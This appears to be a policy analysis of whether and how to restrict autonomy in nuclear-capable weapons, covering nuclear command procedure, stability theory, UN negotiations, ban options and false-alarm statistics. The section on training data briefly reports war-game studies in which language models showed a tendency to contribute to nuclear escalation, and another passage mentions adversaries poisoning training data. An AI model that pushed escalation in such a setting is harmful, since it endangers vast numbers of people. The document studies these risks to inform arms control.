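# Special limits on autonomy in nuclear-capable weapon systems and their effect on nuclear stability

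## Background on autonomy in nuclear-capable systems and nuclear stability

A nuclear-capable system is a platform or missile that can carry a nuclear weapon, whether or not it has one aboard. A machine is autonomous when it performs a task for some period without human input. Nuclear forces have relied on automation for decades in missile guidance, the satellites that watch for launches and the networks that carry orders. As artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed aircraft and vessels improve, militaries can give machines more tasks. Some governments and analysts want tighter limits on autonomy in nuclear-capable systems than in other weapons. Their main concern is nuclear stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or is likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

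### From sensor to detonation

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of an attack, support the decision and transmit the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The American procedure for these steps is the best documented. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reconstructed it for the Federation of American Scientists from official papers and interviews with former officials. The sequence below assumes that an adversary has launched missiles at the United States.

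Warning is the first step, and it is nearly all automated. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost immediately after launch. The data pass through ground stations to three command centres, which monitor North American airspace, the nuclear forces and military operations as a whole. Ground radars detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch.

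Human duty teams assess processed data and report how confident they are that an attack is real. They compare sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one should show up as a disagreement with the other. This check may come too late because, as Knight-Boyle notes, a president might order a launch before the radars have provided any data.

People also advise the president. Officers bring progressively more senior people into a conference, and finally the president. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably brief the options. Planners and lawyers have worked out most of these years ahead. Planners can build a small new option during a crisis, but planning a strike of hundreds of weapons against new objectives would take too long.

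The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would face no such deadline, and officers would have time to ask questions.

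To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code from a card. The command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Staff could send it within a minute.

Launching the weapons also requires people, who check the message against codes kept in a safe. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. They enter the plan number into computers that set the targets, then turn their keys together, though two crews are enough to launch the missiles. These missiles could leave within two minutes of the order. A submarine would need about 15 minutes and, reportedly, four people to take part.

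Once a ballistic missile is launched, people play no part in its flight and cannot recall or disarm it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), one of the fullest treatments of autonomy in nuclear forces, describes how the missile holds its trajectory and steers to the target people assigned to it, using inertial sensors and sometimes star sightings.

A rule of "no autonomy in nuclear systems" is unworkable because it would outlaw every ballistic missile in service and the satellites that warn of attack. In the sequence from attack warning to missile flight, humans are most involved in the middle, from assessment to turning the keys, and least involved at the two ends, so a usable restriction has to name the task it covers.

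### Platforms, vehicles and kinds of machine

A limit on autonomy also has to specify which systems it covers. A launch platform is the aircraft, submarine, vehicle or silo from which a nuclear weapon is launched. A delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target and is not meant to return. Russia's long-range torpedo Poseidon is a delivery vehicle by this definition, although it travels like a small uncrewed submarine. Some platforms are dual-capable, meaning they can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons.

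The distinction matters because a state can send an armed platform on patrol before anyone has decided to attack, whereas it launches an ordinary missile only after that decision. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the distinction is less clear for a delivery vehicle that can loiter while it awaits authority to strike, since its launch would not by itself mean that an attack was under way. A drafter who wants a limit to cover such vehicles should state that explicitly.

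"Uncrewed" means only that no person is on board. A remotely controlled aircraft is uncrewed, but a pilot on the ground flies it over a link that can fail. A crewed aircraft may also perform some tasks autonomously. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as 3000.09, governs American practice and covers autonomous functions in both crewed and remotely operated platforms.

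Automation and autonomy have no sharp boundary between them. People tend to call a machine automated when it follows a fixed routine and autonomous when it handles more varied conditions for longer without help. Horowitz and colleagues use both words for systems that run on if-then rules written by human experts. Militaries have long used such systems in nuclear operations. They are reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in situations the experts did not foresee.

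Machine-learning software derives its own patterns from data, and engineers may not be able to tell in advance how it will respond to a new case. An adversary can corrupt the training data or feed a trained network false inputs that it misidentifies with high confidence. For these reasons, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks independently and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late.

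That expectation is now out of date for the supporting tasks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force by 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. People still interpret the warning, but machine-learning software may increasingly affect what they see.

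### In, on and out of the loop

With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person's positive input before it acts, as when a missile officer must turn a key to launch. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts while a person supervises and can override it, as would a launch system that fired after a countdown unless an officer cancelled it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine acts without supervision for the period in question, as a ballistic missile does in flight.

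These phrases describe a person's position but not whether the person's judgment affects the decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the operators had the final authority to fire but trusted incorrect signals from an automated radar system. Army investigators found that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, had contributed.

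Human control is a more demanding standard than having a human in the loop. It means that a person with the information, time and power to decide makes the decision, and that the machine cannot proceed without it. A president with only a few minutes and data from one type of sensor may not meet this standard, even if there is no AI in the system.

Existing definitions of autonomous weapons are of limited help to someone drafting nuclear limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons, no definition has international agreement, and the US definition is based on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023)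 gives the fuller wording, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

An ordinary ballistic missile falls outside this definition because people chose its target. Warning software also falls outside it because it is not a weapon, though an error there could do more damage than an error in guidance. The wording may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. A treaty or law that adopts the American definition by reference would also adopt its revisions, so a drafter would do better to write the definition out.

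### What makes a nuclear balance stable

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic definition of nuclear stability in 1960, under which a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side could strike first and destroy the other's means of retaliation. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has second-strike capability, and it does not need to rush to launch its weapons.

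Suppose that state A could destroy 95 of state B's 100 missiles in a surprise attack and intercept the remaining five. If A thought war was unavoidable, it would do better to strike first. B knows this, so it has a reason to fire on an uncertain warning before it loses its missiles. A knows this too, which makes waiting more dangerous for A as well. If 40 of B's missiles were instead on submarines that A could not find, A could no longer escape retaliation by striking first, and B could wait to see whether the warning was real without risking its ability to retaliate.

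Schelling's test concerns the forces on each side. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), a report for the Arms Control Association, defines the wider term "strategic stability" by behaviour, as nuclear-armed states refraining from using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Two states could pass Schelling's test and still fail Klare's, for instance if one mistook a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. A working definition therefore has to include war by mistake as well as the incentive to strike first.

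Restricting automation in nuclear-capable systems could strengthen or weaken nuclear stability. Automation that carries orders through jamming or sifts warning data faster may protect a second-strike capability and give leaders more time, in which case a ban would remove a source of stability. But the same automation could also make a system harder for its users to understand and encourage them to defer to it.

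Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to weigh these effects according to how secure they believe their forces are. A state that fears a disarming attack may accept the risks of automation, which offers little to a state confident in its ability to retaliate. The argument is mostly theoretical, though it has some support from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a semi-automated system to ensure retaliation. If the argument is right, the states whose restraint matters most will find limits on autonomy hardest to accept.

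### Always and never

Commanders want nuclear weapons that always work when ordered and never work otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the always/never dilemma and thought that no organisation could fully meet both demands. Locks, sealed codes and rules that require two people to act together help meet the "never" demand. Knight-Boyle thinks these safeguards make a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely. But each safeguard must also work under attack, because a crew that never receives the unlocking code cannot carry out a valid order.

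Measures to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when ordered make a wrongful launch harder to prevent. Since two crews can fire a whole squadron's missiles, six of its ten launch officers could refuse and the missiles could still be launched. This keeps the squadron usable if an attack cuts off most of its crews, but it also makes refusal a poor check on an unlawful or mistaken order.

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Automation made this step easier to take because, according to reports from the 1990s that Horowitz and colleagues cite, either country could restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds. However, Russian missiles also reportedly return to their American targets automatically if they launch without a flight plan. The safeguard would therefore fail in an accidental Russian launch, when it would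 matter most.

The dispute over prompt launch involves the same dilemma. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics want the United States to give up the option of launching before enemy warheads land, because leaders have received false warnings before and a hasty response to another could start a war. Defenders answer that the president can always wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Much depends on whether a leader under that pressure would wait, which has never been tested.

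### Escalation that nobody chose

Accidental escalation is an escalatory act that a state did not intend, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. For example, a software fault could send a nuclear-armed drone across an adversary's border.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when an actor deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses an adversary's red line. For example, a state might bomb a radar to win a conventional battle, unaware that its opponent also relies on that radar for nuclear warning.

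Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party sets off a conflict between two states. For example, hackers could take over one country's armed drone and use it to attack another.

Better engineering and the ability to recall a weapon help against accidents, but they don't address a strike that works as planned and hits something the attacker misunderstood. The remedy for that misunderstanding is to keep nuclear and conventional systems apart or to tell the adversary which is which. Security is the main protection against a third party. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war to date, although accidents have raised tensions between states many times.

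### The choices in order

A drafter first has to decide whether nuclear-capable systems need a rule of their own. If they do, the drafter next has to decide what to forbid in warning, advice and launch decisions, what to forbid in uncrewed carriers, and how far to separate nuclear from conventional platforms. The remaining decisions are how to treat conventional autonomous systems that threaten nuclear forces, which legal or political instrument to use, and how to check compliance. The test at each step is whether the limit would make nuclear war less likely.

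## Decide whether nuclear-capable systems need a rule of their own

The usual reason for a separate nuclear rule is the harm one failure could do. An autonomous gun that mistakes a bus for an army truck may kill everyone aboard, but its owner can withdraw it, investigate and change the software. A nuclear detonation could kill hundreds of thousands of people and start a wider war before anyone had worked out what went wrong. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) cites these stakes as the reason people, never machines, must decide on nuclear use and bear the blame for it.

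If a wrongful conventional strike kills ten people and a wrongful nuclear strike kills a million, the nuclear system has to fail 100,000 times less often to produce the same expected number of deaths. This rough calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make the requirement stricter still. Horowitz and colleagues observe that consequences on this scale make it hard to estimate how safe is safe enough.

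The harm from a nuclear detonation justifies a very strict standard for any task that could lead to one. But a mistaken officer can do as much damage as a faulty program, so a limit on autonomy also requires reason to think that machines would fail more often than people, or in ways that people would be slower to catch. The argument also doesn't apply to every task in the nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists predictive maintenance among the tasks that AI could make more efficient, but insists on meaningful human control of nuclear decisions.

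### What a machine could learn from

The shortage of data is part of that further reason. Machine-learning software depends on examples, but the only wartime uses of nuclear weapons were at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when only one side had the bomb. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a common concern that past nuclear crises are too few to train a system on. Developers might turn instead to large language models, which learn from general text. The report cites several studies and war games in which such models showed a potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use.

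The shortage of data is worse for some tasks than for others. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that sensor data on missile launches exist. Engineers can add simulated data for newer missiles by modelling how their rockets burn. Failures of warning systems are much rarer, so developers would have to construct most of the examples. Secrecy makes the shortage harder to fix because nuclear forces cannot share data and models openly, as civilian developers do to improve their software.

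Training data is much easier to get for flying a patrol route, since conventional aircraft can practise it every day. Deciding in a crisis whether a radar track is the start of an attack is harder, because the training data may include many similar tracks but no such attack. There is almost no data for predicting how an enemy leader will respond to a strike.

People have no experience of nuclear war either. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite system reported five American missiles at its highest confidence level. He thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he reported a malfunction, and he was right. His case suggests that a person can doubt a machine for reasons outside its data, but it is only one case, and another officer might have passed the warning on. Without data on nuclear war, nobody can show beforehand that a machine would do well.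 This does not prove that people would do better, but it is reason enough for a limit if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to hand the decision to a machine.

### Who would have to agree

A rule for nuclear-capable systems needs the consent of far fewer governments than a rule for all autonomous weapons, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, Greene (2023) thinks that states are more likely to reach agreement on nuclear weapons outside full human control than on nuclear weapons in general. He wants the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to lead the negotiation, and he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union reached nuclear agreements during the Cold War despite deep distrust.

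All five have since accepted human control in some form. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) lists a joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, a statement by the American and Chinese presidents, and a Russian report that gives human judgement a decisive role. It lists nothing from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, expected little serious opposition to the principle but thought that agreeing on wording acceptable to the nuclear powers would take skilful diplomacy.

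That caution seems right. Su and colleagues found broad agreement on human control in nuclear decisions, but states have not defined which actions a person must oversee. Human control may mean a person in the loop to one government and a person on the loop to another. Kimball adds that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how each would apply the principle. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in early 2026.

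National pledges are also easy to reverse. Greene points out that the American commitment depends partly on rivals showing the same restraint, and he fears that Washington would reconsider if Russia or China fielded autonomous systems. This supports a shared rule, but his own proposal would ban even research on semi-autonomous nuclear weapons, which he says include Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system that Russia reportedly still keeps as a backup. Russia would have to give up that backup to comply, and its general statement about human judgement is weak evidence that it would.

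Few states have nuclear weapons, so a short declaration on human control is quite likely. A rule that required any of them to change a weapon or a procedure would be harder to agree on, though still easier than persuading every country that makes military drones to accept one.

### The gap in the UN talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Boulanin's *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) argued that this setting led the talks to largely overlook nuclear weapons and strategic stability. He was writing early in the debate, but later evidence supports him. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) reports that autonomous weapons had dominated the debate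 on military AI until then.

The *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the group of governmental experts that conducts the talks (the GGE on LAWS), does not mention nuclear weapons, escalation or stability. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Its prohibitions come from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. For example, it bars autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires.

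A nuclear-armed drone could pass this test and still be dangerous. Suppose it patrols on its own, but a person decides whether to release the weapon. Under the draft, it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target. If it strays across a border, rules about the conduct of attacks are of little help because it has attacked nobody. The neighbouring state may still believe that a nuclear strike has begun.

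It is also unclear whether the definition covers a machine that decides when to fire at a target people chose earlier, because its owner could argue that the machine did not select the target. The draft partly addresses this by including weapons for which an operator sets the target's parameters, but describing a type of target is different from entering a city's coordinates. Like the American definition, the draft leaves out warning software.

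This gap is in the Geneva talks rather than the UN as a whole, since the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems in December 2025. The Geneva talks will not fill the gap soon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a conference in November 2026 gave states two more years to work out a possible accord. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend the accord's legal status, and that a binding protocol is one option. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes the weak mandate to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". A drafter who relied on this process would wait until 2028 for a text that might not bind any state and, as now worded, would not address nuclear stability.

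### Whether a general rule would be enough

Opponents of a special rule can answer that an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead is still an autonomous weapon. The Geneva definition refers to "one or more weapons" without specifying what they carry, so a well-drafted general rule could cover nuclear ones as well. A general rule would also apply to a dual-capable drone whatever it carried. A nuclear-only rule might apply only when the drone carried a nuclear bomb rather than a conventional one, and an adversary could not tell the difference.

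The difficulty is what states would accept. A phrase at the start of the draft's definition limits it to the scope of the CCW, but the phrase is in brackets because states have not agreed on it. Another passage allows certain types of systems to be excluded later. Nuclear-armed states would have a strong motive to seek an exclusion, because critics could read a ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited as a judgement on nuclear weapons themselves. Su and colleagues report that applying the principles from these talks to nuclear systems remains contentious.

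Politics in the CCW make matters worse, because its 128 parties decide by consensus and any one of them can block a text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries at the November conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, lists Britain and France among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement and China among those open to a new protocol. Most of the countries that would have to apply a nuclear rule are therefore resisting a binding general rule on autonomous weapons.

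Even if the draft covered nuclear weapons, its standard might be too loose. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the degree of control can vary from case to case. That flexibility makes sense for weapons that range from missile defences on ships to small drones, but a drafter would want a single standard for the release of a nuclear weapon in any context. A general rule could include that standard only through a specific nuclear provision.

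### What a special rule might imply

Advocates of a broad treaty worry that if governments forbid autonomy only in nuclear weapons, they may appear to accept it in all others. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Blanchard reports that some policymakers think overly modest or narrow rules are likely to foreclose meaningful regulation later. Others see even a non-binding text as a step towards law that also shapes behaviour. Blanchard is describing the debate on autonomous weapons in general, but the disagreement applies equally to a nuclear-only rule.

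A similar worry is that a pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control may suggest that the weapons themselves are acceptable as long as a person gives the order. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some reason to take this seriously. The American and Russian reports to the conference both contained assurances about human involvement. According to Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers then forced out passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The assurances may not have caused the refusal, since those governments have resisted such commitments for years, but they did give the governments something to offer instead.

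Drafters can address the legal implication with a sentence stating that the rule does not affect the legality of any nuclear weapon or conventional autonomous weapon, and that its parties remain free to accept stricter limits. The Arms Control Association does something similar when it asks for human control but also notes that the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons bans any use of them.

No such clause can stop a government from claiming that it has already done its part. How much that matters depends on what the nuclear rule would displace. By 2026 the wider talks had gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty, though no nuclear rule existed that could have held them back. Including the nuclear rule in a broader text also carries a risk. Kimball recounts that the original 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included human control over nuclear use, but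 the published version left it out. Drafters can drop a nuclear provision from a broad text, but it would be the whole subject of a separate one.

### Banning what nobody plans to build

A ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons might forbid something that no state intends to make. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that no nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle could identify, select and engage a target without meaningful human control. They found no American plan to introduce one that could. The B-21 bomber was to have optional autonomy only on non-nuclear missions. Greene knew of no nuclear system that could fire on a target without human approval.

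Russia is the least certain case. In 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, without disclosing how autonomous they would be. Hruby and Miller thought that Poseidon was probably semi-autonomous, with people choosing the detonation point before launch. They inferred this from its very large warhead, which does not need precise aiming.

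The absence of plans can also favour a ban, because governments give up a weapon more readily before they have spent money on it, trained crews for it and built a strategy around it. Hruby and Miller expected fully autonomous systems to become more attractive if air and space defences improved substantially or stockpiles shrank. Each remaining weapon would then need a better chance of getting through. Their forecast is a reason to settle the matter early.

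Such a ban could not lower the risk from systems in use today, because militaries are adopting AI mainly for supporting tasks. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret large streams of data. A government could sign a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, change nothing in its warning centres and describe the problem as solved. The ban is a useful precaution against a future arms race, but it should not replace limits on the software that already shapes what commanders see.

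### Automation that makes nuclear forces safer

The most serious objection is that a nuclear rule could remove automation that makes nuclear forces safer or gives leaders more time. For example, if an attack destroys a communications relay station, software that monitors the whole network could send the president's order by another path. Hruby and Miller think this would probably be stabilising, because a state that can repair its communications quickly has less reason to respond to damage with nuclear escalation.

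They are also fairly positive about software that gives leaders a fuller picture of events. If panic spread on social media during a crisis, it might help show that no massive attack was under way. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the US military to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. But he thinks the dangers of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The findings on escalation that Su and colleagues cite are a reason to be cautious about his proposal for language models, but he and the arms controllers largely agree on launch decisions.

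Each of these benefits also brings a risk. AI that defends a network against hackers gives them a new target, as Hruby and Miller point out, and an improvement on only one side may alarm the other. They see a similar trade-off in autonomous delivery vehicles. A vehicle that can manoeuvre around defences strengthens its owner's second-strike capability, but an adversary cannot predict what it will do and may assume the worst. Hruby and Miller judge that this unpredictability tends to cancel the stabilising effect.

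The objection therefore counts against a blanket ban on AI in nuclear systems, but not against a rule limited to particular tasks. A state can reroute messages automatically while people still decide what the messages contain. Some tasks are harder to classify as allowed or banned, such as filtering the warnings that reach a president, and the drafter has to consider each of those separately.

### A ban until the technology is proven

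Hruby and Miller recommend banning fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems until people better understand the technology and have proved it. Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, and became the US under secretary for nuclear security the month before publication. NTI published the paper with a note that the views in it were not necessarily those of its board, although people often cite the recommendation as NTI's.

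Hruby and Miller use "full autonomy" to mean abilities such as changing course, avoiding obstacles or interceptors, identifying a target, loitering or returning home, all without human involvement. In 2021 the available software still struggled to recognise objects reliably, respond in real time, navigate without satellite positioning and resist cyberattacks. Developers were building autonomous systems before they had settled how to test them or make them fail safely. An agreement on a ban could later permit some semi-autonomy as these problems eased. Hruby and Miller also say states should avoid automated retaliation, and they make no similar allowance for it.

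Nuclear specialists Jessica Cox and Heather Williams suggested a narrower alternative, which would ban or limit only those fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller thought this might deserve attention as the technology matured, but for the time being they preferred to ban all fully autonomous systems, partly because they expected compliance with a full ban to be easier to verify.

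The weak point of the conditional ban is the word "until". They recommend new test methods, a framework for judging risk and ways to ensure that a system fails safely, but they don't say what standard a system must meet before the ban ends. They also offer a model declaration that fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems "will not be developed", with no time limit. Anyone who drafts a rule based on the conditional ban has to supply the standard, and it is difficult to see what would satisfy it.

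Testing alone probably could not show that a system has a very low failure rate. If a system has a probability *p* of failing on each trial, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this chance falls to 5 per cent at *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an armed drone wrongly releases its weapon on fewer than one patrol in a million, engineers would therefore need about three million patrols without a wrongful release. Twenty aircraft flying one patrol a day each would take roughly 410 years to complete them.

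Simulation could supply the required number of trials in days, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated crises were, and developers would have to invent those crises because they lack real ones. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble future use. In a war, an adversary would look for conditions that the tests had missed. After each significant software update, engineers would have to show that the earlier results still held.

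Years of flights by uncrewed conventional aircraft could show how often they lose their way, lose contact or fail to return when ordered, but would reveal little about whether software can judge when to use a nuclear weapon.

Engineers could also try to prove that an error would be harmless. A lock that physically prevents release without a human commander's code does not depend on the flight software working correctly. Its designers can examine and test it separately, as they do with existing locks on nuclear weapons. This evidence might persuade a cautious government to let a machine fly the aircraft. But a person would still decide whether to release the weapon, so the evidence would support lifting the ban on autonomous flight and keeping the ban on autonomous release.

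Even reliable weapons could undermine stability. Hruby and Miller justify the ban partly by how adversaries might react to unpredictable weapons, but a perfectly reliable drone loitering near a border could frighten a neighbouring state just as much. One state's secret test results would not reassure another. The condition for relaxing the limit would have to include the judgement of the states these weapons could target, for example by requiring all parties to agree first. Otherwise, each government could declare the technology proven as soon as it wanted the weapon.

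It would therefore be sensible to permanently ban machines from deciding to launch or release nuclear weapons, and to place a separate ban, open to review, on autonomy in moving them. If the parties cannot agree at a review, the second ban should continue.

### Three ways to write the rule

The arguments for special treatment are strong enough to justify a nuclear provision, as long as it specifies the tasks it covers and leaves protective automation alone. It could stand alone or form the stricter tier of a general rule. The Arms Control Association's submission is close to a tiered rule. The association asks for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that operate in combat without continuous human supervision, and for nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any nuclear use, either through coordinated action or in a binding agreement.

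A tiered rule would cover the most weapons, including some conventional ones that might threaten nuclear forces. But a dispute over ordinary drones could hold up the nuclear tier, so a drafter should allow that tier to take effect first. Each score below is a judgement based on the evidence above and on the assumption that the rule is binding.

| Option | Coverage | Chance of agreement | Side effects |
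|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-only rule | **Medium.** Can reach launch decisions, armed carriers and warning software. Leaves out conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. | **Medium.** Nine states matter most, and five have accepted human control in some form. They have not agreed what it requires. | **Medium.** Governments may cite it as a reason to do nothing about conventional autonomy or disarmament. Could block useful automation if the wording is too broad. |
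| General rule on autonomous weapons | **Medium.** Wide for conventional weapons. On the present Geneva draft, doubtful for nuclear weapons and absent for warning software. | **Low.** The CCW needs consensus among 128 parties, and Russia, the United States and Israel opposed the latest push for binding rules. | **Medium.** Does not single out conventional autonomy as acceptable, but may apply too loose a standard to nuclear release or prompt nuclear states to demand an exemption. |
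| General rule with a stricter nuclear tier | **High.** Covers both kinds of weapon and can add nuclear command tasks. | **Low** as a single package. **Medium** for the nuclear tier if it can take effect alone. | **Low to medium.** Least likely to imply approval of other weapons. Negotiators may delay the nuclear tier or trade it away. |

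## Set the limit for warning, advice and launch decisions

The simplest limit would forbid machines to launch nuclear weapons. It would meet little resistance, since *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, as having promised some form of human control. But a launch crew acts on an order, the president who gives the order acts on a briefing, and the briefing depends on what sensors and computers reported a few minutes earlier. An early error can lead to a launch even when humans give the order and carry it out. A useful limit therefore needs separate rules for warning, assessment, advice, transmission of the order and launch.

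### Warning

On 5 October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland warned NORAD, the command centre that watches North American airspace, that a massive Soviet attack was under way, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Wright notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) that the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would appear. Accounts differ on whether staff calmly checked the system or came close to panic. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

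ADC's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, records a 1957 requirement that the network aim for 100 per cent reliability and reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. But according to Wright, nobody had considered the moon. A confidence figure of this kind probably reflects how closely a signal resembles the attacks the designers imagined. It leaves out the chance that something they never imagined produced the signal, a weakness that machine-learning software shares.

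The computers that process sensor data can also raise a false alarm. NORAD began linking its warning systems into one network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive. On 9 November 1979 an aide woke the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a Soviet missile attack. Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked NORAD computer system, while Wright attributes it to a training tape. Faulty computer chips caused more false warnings in 1980. A limit that covered only sensors would have missed these failures.

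A limit on warning could forbid alarms from automatically triggering changes in the nuclear forces, such as a higher alert level. It could also require both satellites and ground radars to detect an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. Waiting for the radars would take about a third of an intercontinental missile's flight time, so a state that relies on launching its missiles before they are hit would probably reject this requirement.

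Banning machine learning from warning systems altogether would be a mistake. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the optimists' case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, because it can process far more data than people can in the time available. Either improvement would help stability. The danger lies in what an alarm triggers automatically and in how much people trust it, so the limit should apply to those two things and not to the detection software.

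### How much an alarm should count

A labelled illustration shows why a very accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that an attack is under way on 1 day in 1,000,000, that the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

0.999 × 0.000001 / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

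In a million days there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. The chance of at least one false alarm over ten years (3,650 days) is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31 per cent.

The next case adds people who examine each alarm and reject 95 per cent of the false ones. Automation bias could weaken that check, since officers who have repeatedly seen the software be right may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. For now, the table assumes that the check never rejects a real alarm.

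| Human check | Chance that a false alarm passes within ten years | Chance that an alarm that passes is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1% |
| Rejects 95% of false alarms | 2% | 17% |
| Rejects 50% of false alarms | 17% | 2% |

Even with the better check, five out of six alarms that pass are false. An alarm that passes human review is therefore a reason to investigate further and prepare, but still a poor reason to launch.

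Better software could leave the danger unchanged if officers trust it too much. Suppose an upgrade reduces false alarms from 1 day in 10,000 to 1 day in 100,000, but officers come to trust the software so much that they reject only half of the false alarms instead of 95 per cent. A military that tested only the software would find a tenfold improvement, but one false alarm would still get past the officers every 200,000 days on average, the same rate as before the upgrade.

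If the stronger check also rejects one in ten real alarms, the share of attacks that the whole system recognises in time falls from 99.9 to about 90 per cent. On these numbers, the check stops about 950 false alarms for every real one it rejects. That trade-off looks good for a state with a secure second-strike capability. A state whose missiles all sit in known silos could lose its deterrent by missing a real attack, which is one reason why insecure states automate. An adversary that learned of the weakness might also be more tempted to strike, which would raise the chance of attack above one in a million.

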